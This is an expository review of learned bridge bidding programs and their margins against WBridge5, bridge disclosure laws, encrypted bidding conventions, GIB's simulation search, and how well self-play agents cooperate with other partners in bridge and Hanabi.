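The programs with the largest published margins started by learning from examples. Kita and colleagues first trained a network on deals that WBridge5 had bid in SAYC, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with an error of 0.19. Without the examples, they could neither beat WBridge5 nor reproduce the result of Gong and colleagues. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (2024) describes a bidder that combines learning from examples, self-play and a search during the auction. Its margin was 0.98 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals.

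| Bidder | Examples used | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong, Qin and An | Human experts | 0.25 | – |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | None | 0.41 ± 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues, before search | None | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Tian and colleagues, joint policy search | None | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 1,000 |
| *Belief Monte Carlo Search* | Yes | 0.98 | 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5 bidding SAYC | 1.24 ± 0.19 | 1,000 |

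The case that pure self-play can beat WBridge5 in contested auctions depends largely on joint policy search. Training first on examples seems to produce high scores more reliably, but the later self-play may still change the meaning of a SAYC bid so that a human partner would misread it.

No bidder published since 2024 appears to have a larger margin. The most recent results, from September 2026, are in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which included bridge in a study of programs that can play many games. Small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with search added, won about 5% of deals against WBridge5, counting ties as half a win. Programs with rules written by a language model won 10% to 16% when they used search. One set of rules gave credit for suit bids with no upper limit, so the partners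 raised each other to 13-trick contracts they could not make and lost more than 5,000 points per deal. These results are weak evidence of how well self-play could do in bridge, because Li and colleagues were not trying to build a specialist bridge player.

### What the learned opening bids show

Two of the papers include a table of what their program's opening bids show. Each table compares the program's bids with those of SAYC:

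| Opening | SAYC | Yeh and Lin | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1♣ | 12+ points, 3+ clubs | 11+ points | 10+ points |
| 1♦ | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds | 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 8–18 points, at most 3 hearts and 3 spades |
| 1♥ | 12+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts |
| 1♠ | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 16+ points, balanced | 4–16 points, 4–6 spades |
| 1NT | 15–17 points, balanced | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | 12–17 points, balanced |
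| 2♣ | 22+ points | Not used | 6–13 points, 5+ clubs |
| 2♦ | 5–11 points, 6+ diamonds | Not used | 6–13 points, 5+ diamonds |
| 2♥ | 5–11 points, 6+ hearts | 18+ points, 5–6 spades | 8–15 points, 5+ hearts |
| 2♠ | 5–11 points, 6+ spades | Not used | 8–15 points, 5+ spades |

In Yeh and Lin's system, 1♦ shows hearts and 1♥ shows spades. SAYC's transfers use the same one-suit shift, but this system applies it to opening bids. A SAYC player would misread both bids but could learn their meanings in a minute. Tian and colleagues call their program's system semi-natural because most of its suit bids show length in the suit they name. It is also very aggressive and may open 1♥ with four points and four hearts, while SAYC requires 12 points and five hearts.

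The two programs learned without human data and came to use 1♥ for different suits. Some of the difference may be due to the training conditions. Yeh and Lin's program faced opponents who never bid, so it had no need to open weak hands to obstruct them. We therefore can't tell from the tables how much two runs of the same method would differ. Tian and colleagues made their table from one of their best models and did not publish tables for the others.

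Such tables also leave out much of what a partner would need to know. In Tian and colleagues' system, a balanced hand with 14 points and no four-card heart or spade suit fits the descriptions of 1♣, 1♦ and 1NT. The program's choice among them may give its partner information, but the table doesn't include the rule for choosing. A range can also hide exceptions. In two-suit mini-bridge, the 2♥ reply showed two or four hearts but never three, and such a table would list it as "2–4 hearts".

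The researchers chose to measure suit lengths and points because people use them to describe hands. If a network's bids also depend on which suits contain the aces, for example, the table doesn't show it. The table covers only the first bid, although Tian and colleagues' program typically makes 6 to 15 calls in an auction. Passes make up 57% of its calls, but their table doesn't include what a pass shows.

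Yeh and Lin went a little further and tested what the partner could infer. They trained their network both to choose a bid and to estimate the partner's points and the length of each suit, and published its estimates for five randomly chosen auctions. In one, the partner had five spades and five points, and the network estimated 5.1 spades and 5.0 points. In another, it estimated 3.0 diamonds when the partner had five. Yeh and Lin concluded that the bidder's partner could understand the system. But this partner had learned the system along with the bidder, so the test doesn't indicate whether a person could learn to read the same bids.

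### How much of the margin comes from confusing WBridge5

WBridge5 received the learned programs' bids without the explanations that a human pair would have to give. Suppose Tian and colleagues' program opens 1♥ with four points. If WBridge5 interprets this as a SAYC opening of at least 12 points, it overestimates the opener's hand by at least eight and may not bid a game that its own side could make. The learned program would gain IMPs because its opponent misinterpreted the bid, even if the bid was no better at informing its partner.

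Tian and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair because WBridge5 follows human conventions and their program does not. They added that WBridge5 is designed for good results in real card play, while their program was trained to maximize the double-dummy scores that decided the match. They left both problems for future work.

A program that has only played with copies of itself could also misread WBridge5's bids, since it has never encountered that system and nobody explained it to the program. Kita and colleagues' bidder had learned from WBridge5's own auctions, while WBridge5 had no comparable chance to learn the new program's bids. This advantage may account for some of the bidder's larger margin.

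The programs of Li and colleagues bid in ways that WBridge5 had never encountered and lost badly, so unfamiliar bids alone are not enough to win. In Yeh and Lin's experiment the opponents never bid, so confusing the opponents cannot explain the learned program's advantage of 0.3 IMPs. But the experiment still favoured the learned program, which had trained for silent opponents, while WBridge5's system has to work against opponents who bid.

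To measure how much confusion about the learned bids affects contested auctions, researchers could repeat a match after giving WBridge5 a description of each bid in a form it can use. The change in margin would show how much the missing explanations had affected the result. This would require a description of the whole system, which the opening tables do not provide.

### No tests with human partners

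No published experiment appears to have paired a person with a bridge bidder trained without human data. In the matches against WBridge5, each learned bidder had a copy of itself as partner. Tian and colleagues had ten separately trained bidders besides their main one and could have measured cross-play, but they used the ten only as opponents.

The opening tables show that a SAYC player would misunderstand many of the learned bids at first. No one has measured how many IMPs these misunderstandings would lose, or how much of that loss a person could recover by studying the system.

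## The duty to explain a bid, and how the GIB program met it

A learned bidder that plays WBridge5 without explaining its bids breaks a rule that human players must follow. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, ignored the game's disclosure requirements, and that surprising opponents with undisclosed conventions would be illegal in the full game. Disclosure could also help human partners, because a new partner could learn a pair's agreements from any explanation that opponents can use.

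### What partners must tell their opponents

The current Laws of Duplicate Bridge date from 2017. According to the World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge*, revisions to Laws 73 and 89, which cover players' conduct, took effect in January 2024. In 2022, the federation started collecting ideas for a 2027 edition.

The main duty, in Law 40, is to make partnership agreements available to opponents. *Partnership Understandings*, from the Polish bridge federation (PZBS), includes both agreements that partners reach in discussion and those they reach implicitly by playing together. A player may make any call without announcing it first, unless it relies on an undisclosed understanding. Two players who secretly agree that 2♥ shows spades therefore break the law when one of them uses the bid, even though 2♥ is a legal bid.

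Pairs disclose some of their methods before play, on a system card. During the auction, players must alert opponents to certain calls, which include those with special meanings under the World Bridge Federation's alerting policy (2023). Under Law 20, an opponent whose turn it is may also ask about the auction, and the bidder's partner normally answers. The answer must cover the calls made, relevant calls that the player could have made instead, and what the pair's agreements imply about the choice. After a transfer, for example, South would explain that North's 2♥ shows at least five spades. West then knows as much about the agreement as South does, but neither knows North's actual cards.

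Opponents damaged by poor disclosure can receive an adjusted score. At the 2021 world team championships, the World Bridge Federation's *Systems regulations* also allowed a penalty of up to two victory points for a pair that used a convention missing from its card. The pair could not play again until it had corrected the card.

### Explaining an agreement and explaining a judgement

Players do not have to explain why they chose a bid. Suppose South has agreed to open 1NT with 15–17 points but does so with 14 because the hand has a good five-card suit. North should still describe the bid as 15–17. Law 40 permits the departure as long as North has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If South does this regularly, North will come to expect it, and "15–17, or a good 14" becomes an implicit agreement that the pair must disclose.

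Law 75 makes a related distinction between mistaken bids and mistaken explanations. According to PZBS's *Mistaken Explanation or Mistaken Call*, a player who forgets the system and makes the wrong bid commits no offence if partner explains the agreement correctly, but explaining the agreement wrongly is an offence. An agreement exists only if both partners share the same understanding. If they don't, describing one to the opponents is also an offence.

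A discussion on Bridge Base Online (BBO), a website where people often play with robots, applied this distinction to programs. Peter (2026), in *GIBBO convention card and carding?*, suggested that programs relying on training or simulation mostly cannot explain their decisions. Another player replied that good human players can't always explain theirs either, and that both people and robots need only explain their agreements. On this reading, which fits Law 40, a neural network that cannot give its reasons can still meet the duty, provided it describes what its bids show.

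### Restrictions on unusual systems

Disclosure alone is not always enough, because opponents need time to prepare for an unfamiliar system. Law 40 lets organisers ban any agreement that many players in the event might not readily understand. World Bridge Federation's *The WBF Systems Policy 2023* (2023) sorts systems by colour, mainly according to their opening bids:

| Class | Main features |
|---|---|
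| Green | Natural one-level openings that partner may pass |
| Blue | An artificial, strong 1♣ or 1♦ opening, with natural 1♥, 1♠ and 1NT |
| Red | Other artificial one-level openings, or an opening structure that changes with position or scoring conditions |
| Yellow | "Highly Unusual Methods", such as opening at the one level with seven points or fewer in first or second position |

Yeh and Lin's program, which opens 1♦ to show hearts, would be classed as at least Red. Even Tian and colleagues' semi-natural system would be Yellow, the most restricted class, if it makes its four-point 1♥ openings in first or second position.

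The 2023 policy allowed Yellow systems only in the knockout stages of the main world team championships. A pair using one had to submit the full system in English before the event. Its opponents could bring a written defence of up to 50 words and change their own opening bids in response, but the Yellow pair could not change its openings. A 2024 version has replaced this policy.

### Encrypted bidding

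Partners can disclose a convention completely and still exchange information that their opponents cannot decode. The mathematician Peter Winkler developed such methods around 1980. His *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence* starts from the fact that players must explain their agreements but need not reveal what they deduce from their own cards.

In one of his conventions, a reply of 3NT to a 1♠ opening shows support for spades and promises either the ace or the king of spades. If the opener holds the other one, both partners know who has which but their opponents don't, so the partners can use this secret as a key. A 4♦ bid by the opener then shows a diamond "control" (a holding such as the ace or king that stops the opponents from quickly winning tricks in the suit) if the opener has the king of spades, and denies one if the opener has the ace of spades.

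The opponents may hear the whole rule, but it doesn't help them. Let p be the chance that the opener has a diamond control, and suppose that the opener is equally likely to hold the ace or the king of spades in either case. After the 4♦ bid, the opponents' estimate is

(p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p.

The defenders have learned nothing about the diamonds, while the responder knows the answer. Cryptographers call such a key a one-time pad. Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990) took up Winkler's idea in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards* and proved when players can always create a key from the cards they are dealt. In real bridge, the two cases are rarely exactly equally likely, and a defender may guess right.

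Fischer and colleagues report that Great Britain refused to allow one of Winkler's conventions in tournaments. The WBF's 2023 policy prohibits encrypted signals in the play of the cards, but its rules for bidding are less explicit. DinDIP (2010) asked about the bidding rules in *Encrypted bidding*, a thread on the BBO forum. A tournament director replied that encrypted bidding was legal in England and, as he read the rules, under the WBF too. A player who had tried it said that a shared key came up too rarely to be very useful.

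A network could in principle learn an encrypted convention, because its input includes its own cards when it interprets its partner's bid. Training on double-dummy results doesn't reward hiding information from the defenders, but hiding strength during a contested auction might help. The opening tables that researchers publish would be a poor way to detect an encrypted convention. A similar table for Winkler's 4♦ would combine hands with and without a diamond control, so the bid would appear to convey nothing about diamonds.

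### How GIB combines rules with simulation

Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB, which he described in 1999, has a written bidding system, a database of rules that links each auction and type of hand to a bid. The program can also use a rule in reverse to describe the hands that a bid shows. If GIB only followed its database, and the database were complete and correct, its descriptions would always fit its bids.

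But no set of rules is perfect, so Ginsberg added a simulation called Borel search, which can override the database. As Lockhart and colleagues set it out, the search starts with a set of candidate bids, then proceeds as follows:

1. It constructs a set D of deals that fit the player's cards and the auction so far.
2. For each candidate bid b and each deal d, it uses the database to continue the auction for all four players. If the database has no bid for a player, that player passes. The double-dummy result of the final contract gives a score s(b, d).
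3. It chooses the bid with the highest total of s(b, d) over all the deals in D.

Here is an invented example. South opens 1NT, and North has seven points. The database tells North to pass and reserves 3NT for hands with at least ten. In the simulated deals, the partnership can win nine tricks 45% of the time and eight tricks otherwise. Passing scores 150 points with nine tricks and 120 with eight, while 3NT scores 400 with nine and loses 50 with eight. The averages are

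- pass: 0.45 × 150 + 0.55 × 120 = 133.5
- 3NT: 0.45 × 400 − 0.55 × 50 = 152.5

The search therefore chooses 3NT, and the displayed description overstates North's strength by at least three points. The bid may still be sensible, and a good human player might have made it.

The number of simulated deals also matters. A contributor to the BBO forum thread *Bidding from the twelfth dimension* (2024) recalled a BBO representative saying that the paid version of GIB samples "a few dozen". With 36 deals, a pass would outscore the better bid in this example more than a quarter of the time. GIB might therefore bid the same hand differently on another occasion, and no description of 3NT in terms of cards could predict which choice it would make.

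Double-dummy scores cause another problem. A later paper on the program, *GIB* (2011), shows that simulations of card play cannot distinguish a play that wins in every case from one that only postpones a guess, because a player who sees all the cards never guesses wrong. For the same reason, Borel search can overvalue a contract that depends on such a guess.

### Two ways the search fails

Ginsberg reported two problems with the bidding search, which he tried to limit with additional rules of thumb. The first occurs when the database bids too cautiously. Each player's search models the partner as following the database, so it bids more aggressively to compensate. Because both partners do this, the pair overbids. Suppose 25 points are enough for game, but the database requires 27. If each player makes up the two missing points alone, the pair will bid game with 23.

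This coordination failure resembles those in self-play but has a different cause. In Borel search, unlike joint policy search, each player chooses a change that would work if the partner's play stayed the same.

The second problem comes from gaps in the database. Ginsberg's example is a bid of 7♦, to which the database gives a foolish response. A program that only followed the database would rarely encounter this error, since 7♦ is a rare bid. But the search bids 7♦ often, because the bid scores well against simulated opponents, who always respond badly, as real opponents do not.

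Wrongly predicting what the partner will do can be just as harmful. In the BBO forum thread *Robot follow-ups to 4th suit forcing* (2024), a player reconstructed why GIB had made a bid that didn't fit its description. The simulation apparently gave the same score to 3NT and to another bid that would oblige the partner to continue to game. GIB chose the other bid because it came first in the list. In the simulation, the partner followed the database and bid on, but at the table the partner passed.

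### When the displayed description is wrong

BBO uses GIB for many of its robots and displays a description of each bid. Players have reported many descriptions that don't match the robot's hand. In *Is there any way to get absolutely incorrect explanations changed*, one player complains that a robot's bid was described as showing six spades and at least six points when the robot had five spades and only an ace. In *false alert*, cencio (2025) reported that misleading descriptions of robot partners' bids led to wrong contracts. A BBO administrator replied that sometimes no bid fits a hand perfectly, so the robot chooses one meant for a similar hand, as people do.

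That defence works when the description states the agreement correctly and the robot has departed from it. Such a departure resembles a mistaken or unusual call, which is not an offence under Law 75. But one reply in *Robot follow-ups to 4th suit forcing* argued that if the robot's system regularly uses a bid differently, the description should include that use. Otherwise the pair has a concealed partnership understanding. A person who has played thousands of deals with GIB may well have more reason than a newcomer to expect its habits, and would then have to disclose them under the test in Law 40.

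Other mismatches come from the descriptions themselves. A contributor to *Bad treatments* explains that when GIB has no definition for a bid, it generates a description from the bid's level or from a rule written for another situation, so the description doesn't reflect any agreement. *Bidding from the twelfth dimension* gives a case in which GIB described a three-level bid as showing exactly 12 total points. The description misled the people who read it. GIB also used it to construct its simulated deals, and so greatly overestimated the chance that one player held a missing queen.

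These reports show that mismatches occur, but not how often, since players tend to post the hands that annoyed them. A BBO reply in *Faulty Explanations of Bids* (2018) said that the regular robot upgrades mostly fixed problems of this kind and that many remained. With a database, a programmer can at least find and correct the faulty rule.

BBO's newer experimental robot, Ben, learns from past auctions. In *GIB Bid description doesn’t match GIB behavior*, puluke (2025) reports bidding 4NT, which the site described as an invitation to 6NT. The robot replied 5♣, with the description "Zero or three key cards", as if 4NT had asked about aces and the king of trumps. A BBO administrator explained that this robot was Ben, not GIB, and that its descriptions do not always match its decisions. She added that some of its bids are hard to explain clearly.

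### What a neural bidder would need

A neural bidder has no database to consult, but its designers can work out what its bids show. They can deal many random hands, run the network on each, and keep the hands with which it would have made the same calls. More precisely, the probability of a hand h after an auction is proportional to

P(h) × the product, over the player's calls, of the probability that the network makes that call with h.

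Another program could use the resulting sample directly, as GIB uses its simulated deals, but a person needs a short summary. A summary can leave out exceptions, so the designers would have to measure how often it predicts the network's call on new deals, including in later rounds of bidding.

The exemptions that help human players would help a self-play pair much less. People need not disclose inferences that rest on general bridge knowledge, but everything a self-play network has learned about its partner's bids comes from playing with itself. The pair also could not easily excuse an odd bid as one player's judgement, because the partner is a copy of the same network, trained on its habits, and is better placed than the opponents to predict the bid. Under Law 40, almost any regularity in the network's bidding that its copy can use would count as an understanding. GIB has less of this problem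 because its search models the partner as following the database and does not account for the partner's overrides.

The designers would also have to keep the description short. The WBF system card has two sides, and the 2023 policy normally allowed at most six supplementary sheets. A Yellow pair had to describe its later bidding completely, which would take far more room than a table of opening bids.

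The limit is even stricter with a human partner. Law 40 normally forbids players to consult their own system card during the auction, so the person would have to memorize the program's system.

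## A bridge bidder trained to partner a human-style program

A bidder's margin against WBridge5 measures how well it works with a copy of itself. Lockhart and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, also measured how well their bidders worked with a different partner, so their results quantify how much a bidder gains by fitting its partner. They used WBridge5, bidding SAYC, as a stand-in for a human partner, and later tried one bidder with a human expert.

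Two versions of the bidder started from the same imitation of WBridge5. The compatible version then learned to play with WBridge5, while the self-play version learned to play with itself.

### Imitating WBridge5

The training data came from a public set of one million deals that copies of WBridge5 had bid in SAYC. A neural network learned to predict WBridge5's next call from the player's 13 cards and the auction so far. On deals left out of training, it predicted 93.9% of the calls correctly.

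The remaining errors add up over an auction. Kita and colleagues used the same data and counted 12.8 million calls, or about 12.8 per deal. If errors were independent, the network would match every WBridge5 call in only 0.939^12.8 ≈ 45% of auctions. Most of the differences must be minor, though, because the network was only slightly worse than WBridge5 as a partner for WBridge5.

### Searching over sampled deals

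To improve on the imitation, Lockhart and colleagues adapted Borel search, the simulation that GIB uses to override its database. When it is the program's turn, the search works as follows:

1. It takes the four calls to which the current network gives the highest probabilities, leaving out any below one in 10,000.
2. It deals the 39 unseen cards at random. It keeps the deal with a probability equal to the chance that players with those hands would have made the calls heard so far.
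3. For each candidate call, it completes the auction once, drawing the later calls from neural networks, and takes the double-dummy score of the contract.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed about 30 auctions during training, or about 1,000 in a match.
5. It raises the probabilities of the calls that scored well.

GIB simply makes the bid with the best total. In this search, the new probability of a call a is proportional to

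P(a) × exp(V(a) / (t√R)),

where P(a) is the network's probability for the call, V(a) is the total score of the auctions that began with it, and R is the number of completed auctions for all candidates together. The constant t is 300 in training and 100 in a match.

Suppose that with a certain hand the network passes 70% of the time and bids 2♥ otherwise, and that 2♥ scores 50 points more on average. In training, 15 auctions for each call give a total difference of 750 points. The odds of 2♥ rise by a factor of exp(750 / (300√30)) ≈ 1.6, so its probability goes from 30% to 40%. In a match, 500 auctions for each call give a total difference of 25,000 points and a factor of about 2,700, so the program almost always bids 2♥.

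### Two assumptions about the partner

The network then learned to imitate the search's choices, and the search started again from the improved network. Each round took about an hour and covered roughly ten million decisions. The researchers stopped when progress seemed to level off, after six rounds for the compatible version and sixteen for the self-play version.

The other difference between the versions was the partner in the simulated auctions. The compatible version always bid with the original imitation of WBridge5, while the self-play version bid with its own latest network.

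If the compatible version tries 2♥ over 1NT to show hearts instead of spades, the simulated partner still replies 2♠ in every round, so the new meaning loses points and the search makes it rarer. In the self-play version, the partner can change too. If the program starts to open 1♥ with slightly weaker hands, the partner learns to bid a little more cautiously after 1♥, which makes the weaker openings safer. The meaning of a bid can therefore drift through small steps, each of which improves the score when the program takes it.

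The simulated opponents used the latest network in both versions. When Lockhart and colleagues instead used the imitation of WBridge5, the test opponent, the resulting programs did well against the imitation but not against WBridge5 itself. The search had exploited errors that only the imitation made, much as GIB's search exploits gaps in its database. When the opponents also learn, later rounds can remove such errors. The compatible version's fixed partner carried a similar risk, because the search could rely on replies that the real WBridge5 would not make.

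### What a fitting partner is worth

Lockhart and colleagues tested each program on 10,000 new deals and gave it two scores. For the partner score, four copies of WBridge5 first bid a deal. The program then replaces one copy at a time, in each of the four seats, and the score is the total IMPs its side gains or loses. A positive score means the program is a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 is. The team score is the usual margin against WBridge5 when the program partners a copy of itself.

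| Program | Partner score | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | −0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Compatible version, network only | +0.28 ± 0.06 | +0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Compatible version with search | +0.48 ± 0.06 | +0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Self-play version, network only | +0.11 ± 0.06 | +0.57 ± 0.05 |
| Self-play version with search | +0.12 ± 0.07 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |

With search in both cases, the self-play version does better than the compatible one by 0.85 − 0.56 = 0.29 IMPs per deal when the partner is a copy. When the partner is WBridge5, it does worse by 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. If the errors are independent, the standard errors of these differences are

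- with a copy: √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07
- with WBridge5: √(0.07² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.09

Both differences are about four standard errors from zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Each is about three times the 0.1 IMPs that bridge researchers consider a notable gain.

We can also compare each program's team score with its partner score. Both tests put the program in four seats in total, one at a time for the partner score and in pairs for the team score. If its bids were worth the same with any partner, the two scores would be about equal, though not necessarily identical, because IMPs do not grow in proportion to points. The compatible version's team score is higher than its partner score by only 0.08 (standard error 0.08), while the self-play version's is higher by 0.73 (standard error 0.09). About six-sevenths of the self-play version's team margin therefore depends on having a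 copy of itself as partner.

Searching during the match also helped the self-play version unevenly, adding 0.28 IMPs to its team score but only 0.01 to its partner score. The search chose calls that would work well if the partner replied as a copy of the bidder would, but WBridge5 often replied differently. Searching added 0.20 IMPs to both of the compatible version's scores.

Some of the self-play version's advantage when partnered with a copy of itself may come from its longer training, since it learned from about 170 million decisions and the compatible version from 50 million. But the extra training did not make it a better partner for WBridge5.

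The team score of +0.85 was the highest published margin against WBridge5 until 2024. Both versions bid much as WBridge5 does, so they had less opportunity than earlier self-play bidders to gain by confusing it, but they could still have exploited its mistakes. To check, Lockhart and colleagues looked at the deals on which one side never bid, whichever programs held the cards. Errors in the opponents' bidding cannot explain gains on these deals, which made up about a fifth of the total. The best scores on them were +0.37 for a team and +0.24 for a partner of WBridge5.

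If the program that scored +0.85 overall also scored the +0.37, its margin on the remaining deals was about (0.85 − 0.2 × 0.37) / 0.8 ≈ 0.97. Some of this larger margin could come from exploiting WBridge5, but contested auctions also give a good bidder more chances to gain.

### Why the self-play version still fitted WBridge5

Although the self-play version trained only with itself, it was about as good a partner for WBridge5 as another WBridge5. Its partner score of +0.12 is less than two standard errors above zero, so the evidence that it was better is weak. The imitation it started from scored −0.12, so self-play did make it a better partner, but the improvement was much smaller than from training it to partner WBridge5.

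Lockhart and colleagues attribute this to the strong starting policy and the gradual updates. The search design also made large changes difficult. The search never tried a call that the network gave a probability below one in 10,000. Unlike joint policy search, it changed one player's call while the partner's replies stayed the same. Lockhart and colleagues saw no need for joint changes because they began with a fairly strong system.

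The self-play version started with SAYC and drifted from it, so the experiment does not test a system learned from scratch, such as Yeh and Lin's program, which opens 1♦ to show hearts. Pairing such a program with WBridge5 could lose far more than 0.36 IMPs per deal. Lockhart and colleagues list no partner scores for the earlier bidders, although the same seat-by-seat test would work for those programs.

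Starting from an imitation of human play does not always protect cooperation, either. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that in Hanabi, reinforcement learning that began this way produced policies that were weak, unsuited to human partners, or both, unless the training penalised departures from the imitation. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a similar result from 2019 in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, where further training from such an imitation led to a breakdown in cooperation.

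The update formula in the bridge search does contain a penalty of this kind. It gives the probabilities that maximise

(average of V(a)) − t√R × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from P. But P comes from the latest network. The penalty limits how far the program moves in one round, but not how far it can move from SAYC over 16 rounds. In the compatible version, the fixed partner provides the lasting tie to SAYC. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) instead keeps penalising distance from a fixed imitation of human play. Its tests were in Hanabi, and no one appears to have published a bridge test of the method.

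### The trial with a human expert

Lockhart and colleagues also tested the compatible version, without search during play, as the partner of a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors. The expert bid each of 32 deals eight times, once from each seat with the program as partner and once from each seat with WBridge5 as partner. The opponents were always WBridge5. The order was random, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was the partner.

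The expert was told to bid SAYC as if with an unfamiliar human expert, and to ignore anything learned from earlier auctions on the same deal. If exactly the same situation came up again, the expert had to make the same call, which kept changes of mind from affecting the comparison.

The expert's side scored 0.97 IMPs per deal more with the program as partner, with a standard error of 0.76. This score is again a sum over four seats, so it is comparable to the partner scores in the table. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.5 to +2.5. If the two partners were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the program would occur about one time in ten.

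The same network scored +0.28 with WBridge5 as partner, and the human result is also consistent with this. The standard error of 0.76 over 32 deals implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 IMPs per deal (0.76 × √32). If the true gain were 0.28, it would take more than 900 deals, each bid eight times, to put the result two standard errors above zero.

After reviewing the hands, the expert reported that the program followed SAYC and differed from WBridge5 in judgement rather than system. It was slightly more aggressive when both sides were bidding, as modern experts are. It also tended to choose simpler, more direct auctions, which are less likely to go wrong if the partners interpret a bid slightly differently. Little or none of its advantage seemed to come from using double-dummy scores.

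The preference for direct auctions may result from the training. The simulated partner was an imperfect imitation, and the search drew its calls at random, so a long auction gave the partner more chances to make a strange call.

The trial is reasonable evidence that an expert who knows SAYC can play with the program at once, without much loss compared with WBridge5. It cannot establish that the program is the better partner. The one expert tested had helped to develop the program, so they may not be typical and might have recognised its bidding during an auction. The self-play version never played with the expert, so we don't know whether the 0.36 IMP gap between the two versions when partnering WBridge5 would also appear with a human partner.

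### The need for data from one system

Lockhart and colleagues point out that their program learns to cooperate with only one human policy. The method needs an existing program or a large collection of deals to imitate, and all the players in the data must use the same conventions.

If instead half the players used 2♥ over 1NT to show spades and the other half used it to show hearts, a network that learned from all their auctions would sometimes bid 2♥ with spades and sometimes with hearts. The search would then prepare the program for a partner who mixes the two systems, although no real partner does.

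Most players of an unusual bidding system have neither a program that bids it nor a million recorded deals. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that these players might still find it easier to demonstrate their system and improve it through self-play than to program a bidder by hand.

### Later bridge programs

The strongest later bidders also began by learning from examples, but their published results are margins in team matches. Kita and colleagues, for example, did not report how well their bidder did with WBridge5 as its partner. In their match against WBridge5, that program used its native system instead of SAYC, so their bidder had not trained on the system it faced. They have released their trained networks, so other researchers could measure how well the bidder still fits a SAYC partner. In 2026, Li and colleagues also tested only pairs of identical players.

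According to BBO (2024), the bidding network of its robot Ben was trained on GIB's system, and the site shows GIB's descriptions of Ben's bids. In the forum thread *Ben on BBO* (2024), a player reported that Ben had answered Blackwood, a bid of 4NT that asks about aces, with a call showing an even number of key cards and a void (a suit with no cards), when it had neither. Ben's developer wrote that GIB is better where a convention covers the situation, and Ben is better where the system notes don't. Two months later, BBO added bidding rules to make Ben follow conventions such as Blackwood more closely.

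This error shows a weakness in measuring imitation by the share of calls predicted correctly. The measure counts every call equally, but a wrong answer to Blackwood may lead the partner to bid for 12 tricks with two aces missing, while an unusual choice between two natural bids may do no harm.

BBO has also compared its robots by having them replay tournaments that people had played. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* reports that in one tournament, an improved version of Ben averaged 60.5% and the advanced version of GIB averaged 59.0%. These scores combine bidding with card play, so they don't isolate how well either robot's bids suit a human partner.

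## Hanabi agents paired with strangers and with people

Lockhart and colleagues tried their bridge bidder with a single human expert. Hanabi offers more evidence, because researchers have paired learned agents with agents from other training runs, with programs that imitate people, and with people in studies that had nearly 300 participants in all. A convention that a partner cannot understand may lower both the team's score and the partner's trust in the agent. People sometimes distrusted an agent even when they scored well with it.

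### High scores with a copy, almost none with a stranger

Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with two general reinforcement learning methods, Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) and Rainbow, which was originally designed for video games. Each ACHA agent learned from about 20 billion turns, and Rainbow learned from 100 million. They also listed a result for BAD, one of the methods from the communication game. The table compares the average self-play scores of all three methods with those of two hand-written programs. SmartBot keeps track of what each player can know, and FireFlower uses human-style conventions.

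| Program | Two players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 22.19 |
| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.78 |
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.00 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 21.57 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – |

The researchers then ran ACHA's two-player training 50 times with the same settings, took the ten best agents and had each pair play 1,000 games. Every agent averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself. The agents scored far lower with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any of the others. Scores also fell sharply in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

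Bard and colleagues followed the published rule that a team scores zero when it loses its third life. An average score near zero therefore means that the team nearly always lost all its lives, though it may have played a fair number of cards first. The rule has little effect in self-play, because copies of an agent seldom misread each other, but a large effect when strangers play together.

Runs with similar scores learned very different conventions. One ACHA agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to discard the fourth card. The partner did so about 40% of the time after such a hint, compared with 10% of turns overall. Another agent used the different colours to indicate which card the partner should play. If these two agents play together, a hint meant to prompt a harmless discard may cause the partner to play a card that doesn't fit, which loses the team a life.

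Rainbow's runs, by contrast, ended with nearly the same strategy. The agents mostly gave rank hints, which usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the runs converged partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action and so has fewer strategies to choose from. Separate runs can therefore agree because the learner is limited, even if outsiders would not guess their convention. The best Rainbow agent also failed when paired with the ACHA agents.

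ACHA agents did no better with SmartBot, a hand-written partner. SmartBot crashed every time because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code assumes nobody would make. After some simple fixes, the teams scored zero.

Self-play scores have since come close to the maximum, so the open problem is play with other partners. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes the program Ataraxos, which averages 24.65 points out of 25 in two-player games and gets a perfect score in 78% of them.

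### What Other-Play changed between programs

Hu and colleagues tested whether Other-Play, which shuffles the colours independently for each player during training, would help agents from separate runs play together. They trained agents with and without Other-Play, using two versions of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. In the second version, agents also learn to predict whether each of their own cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

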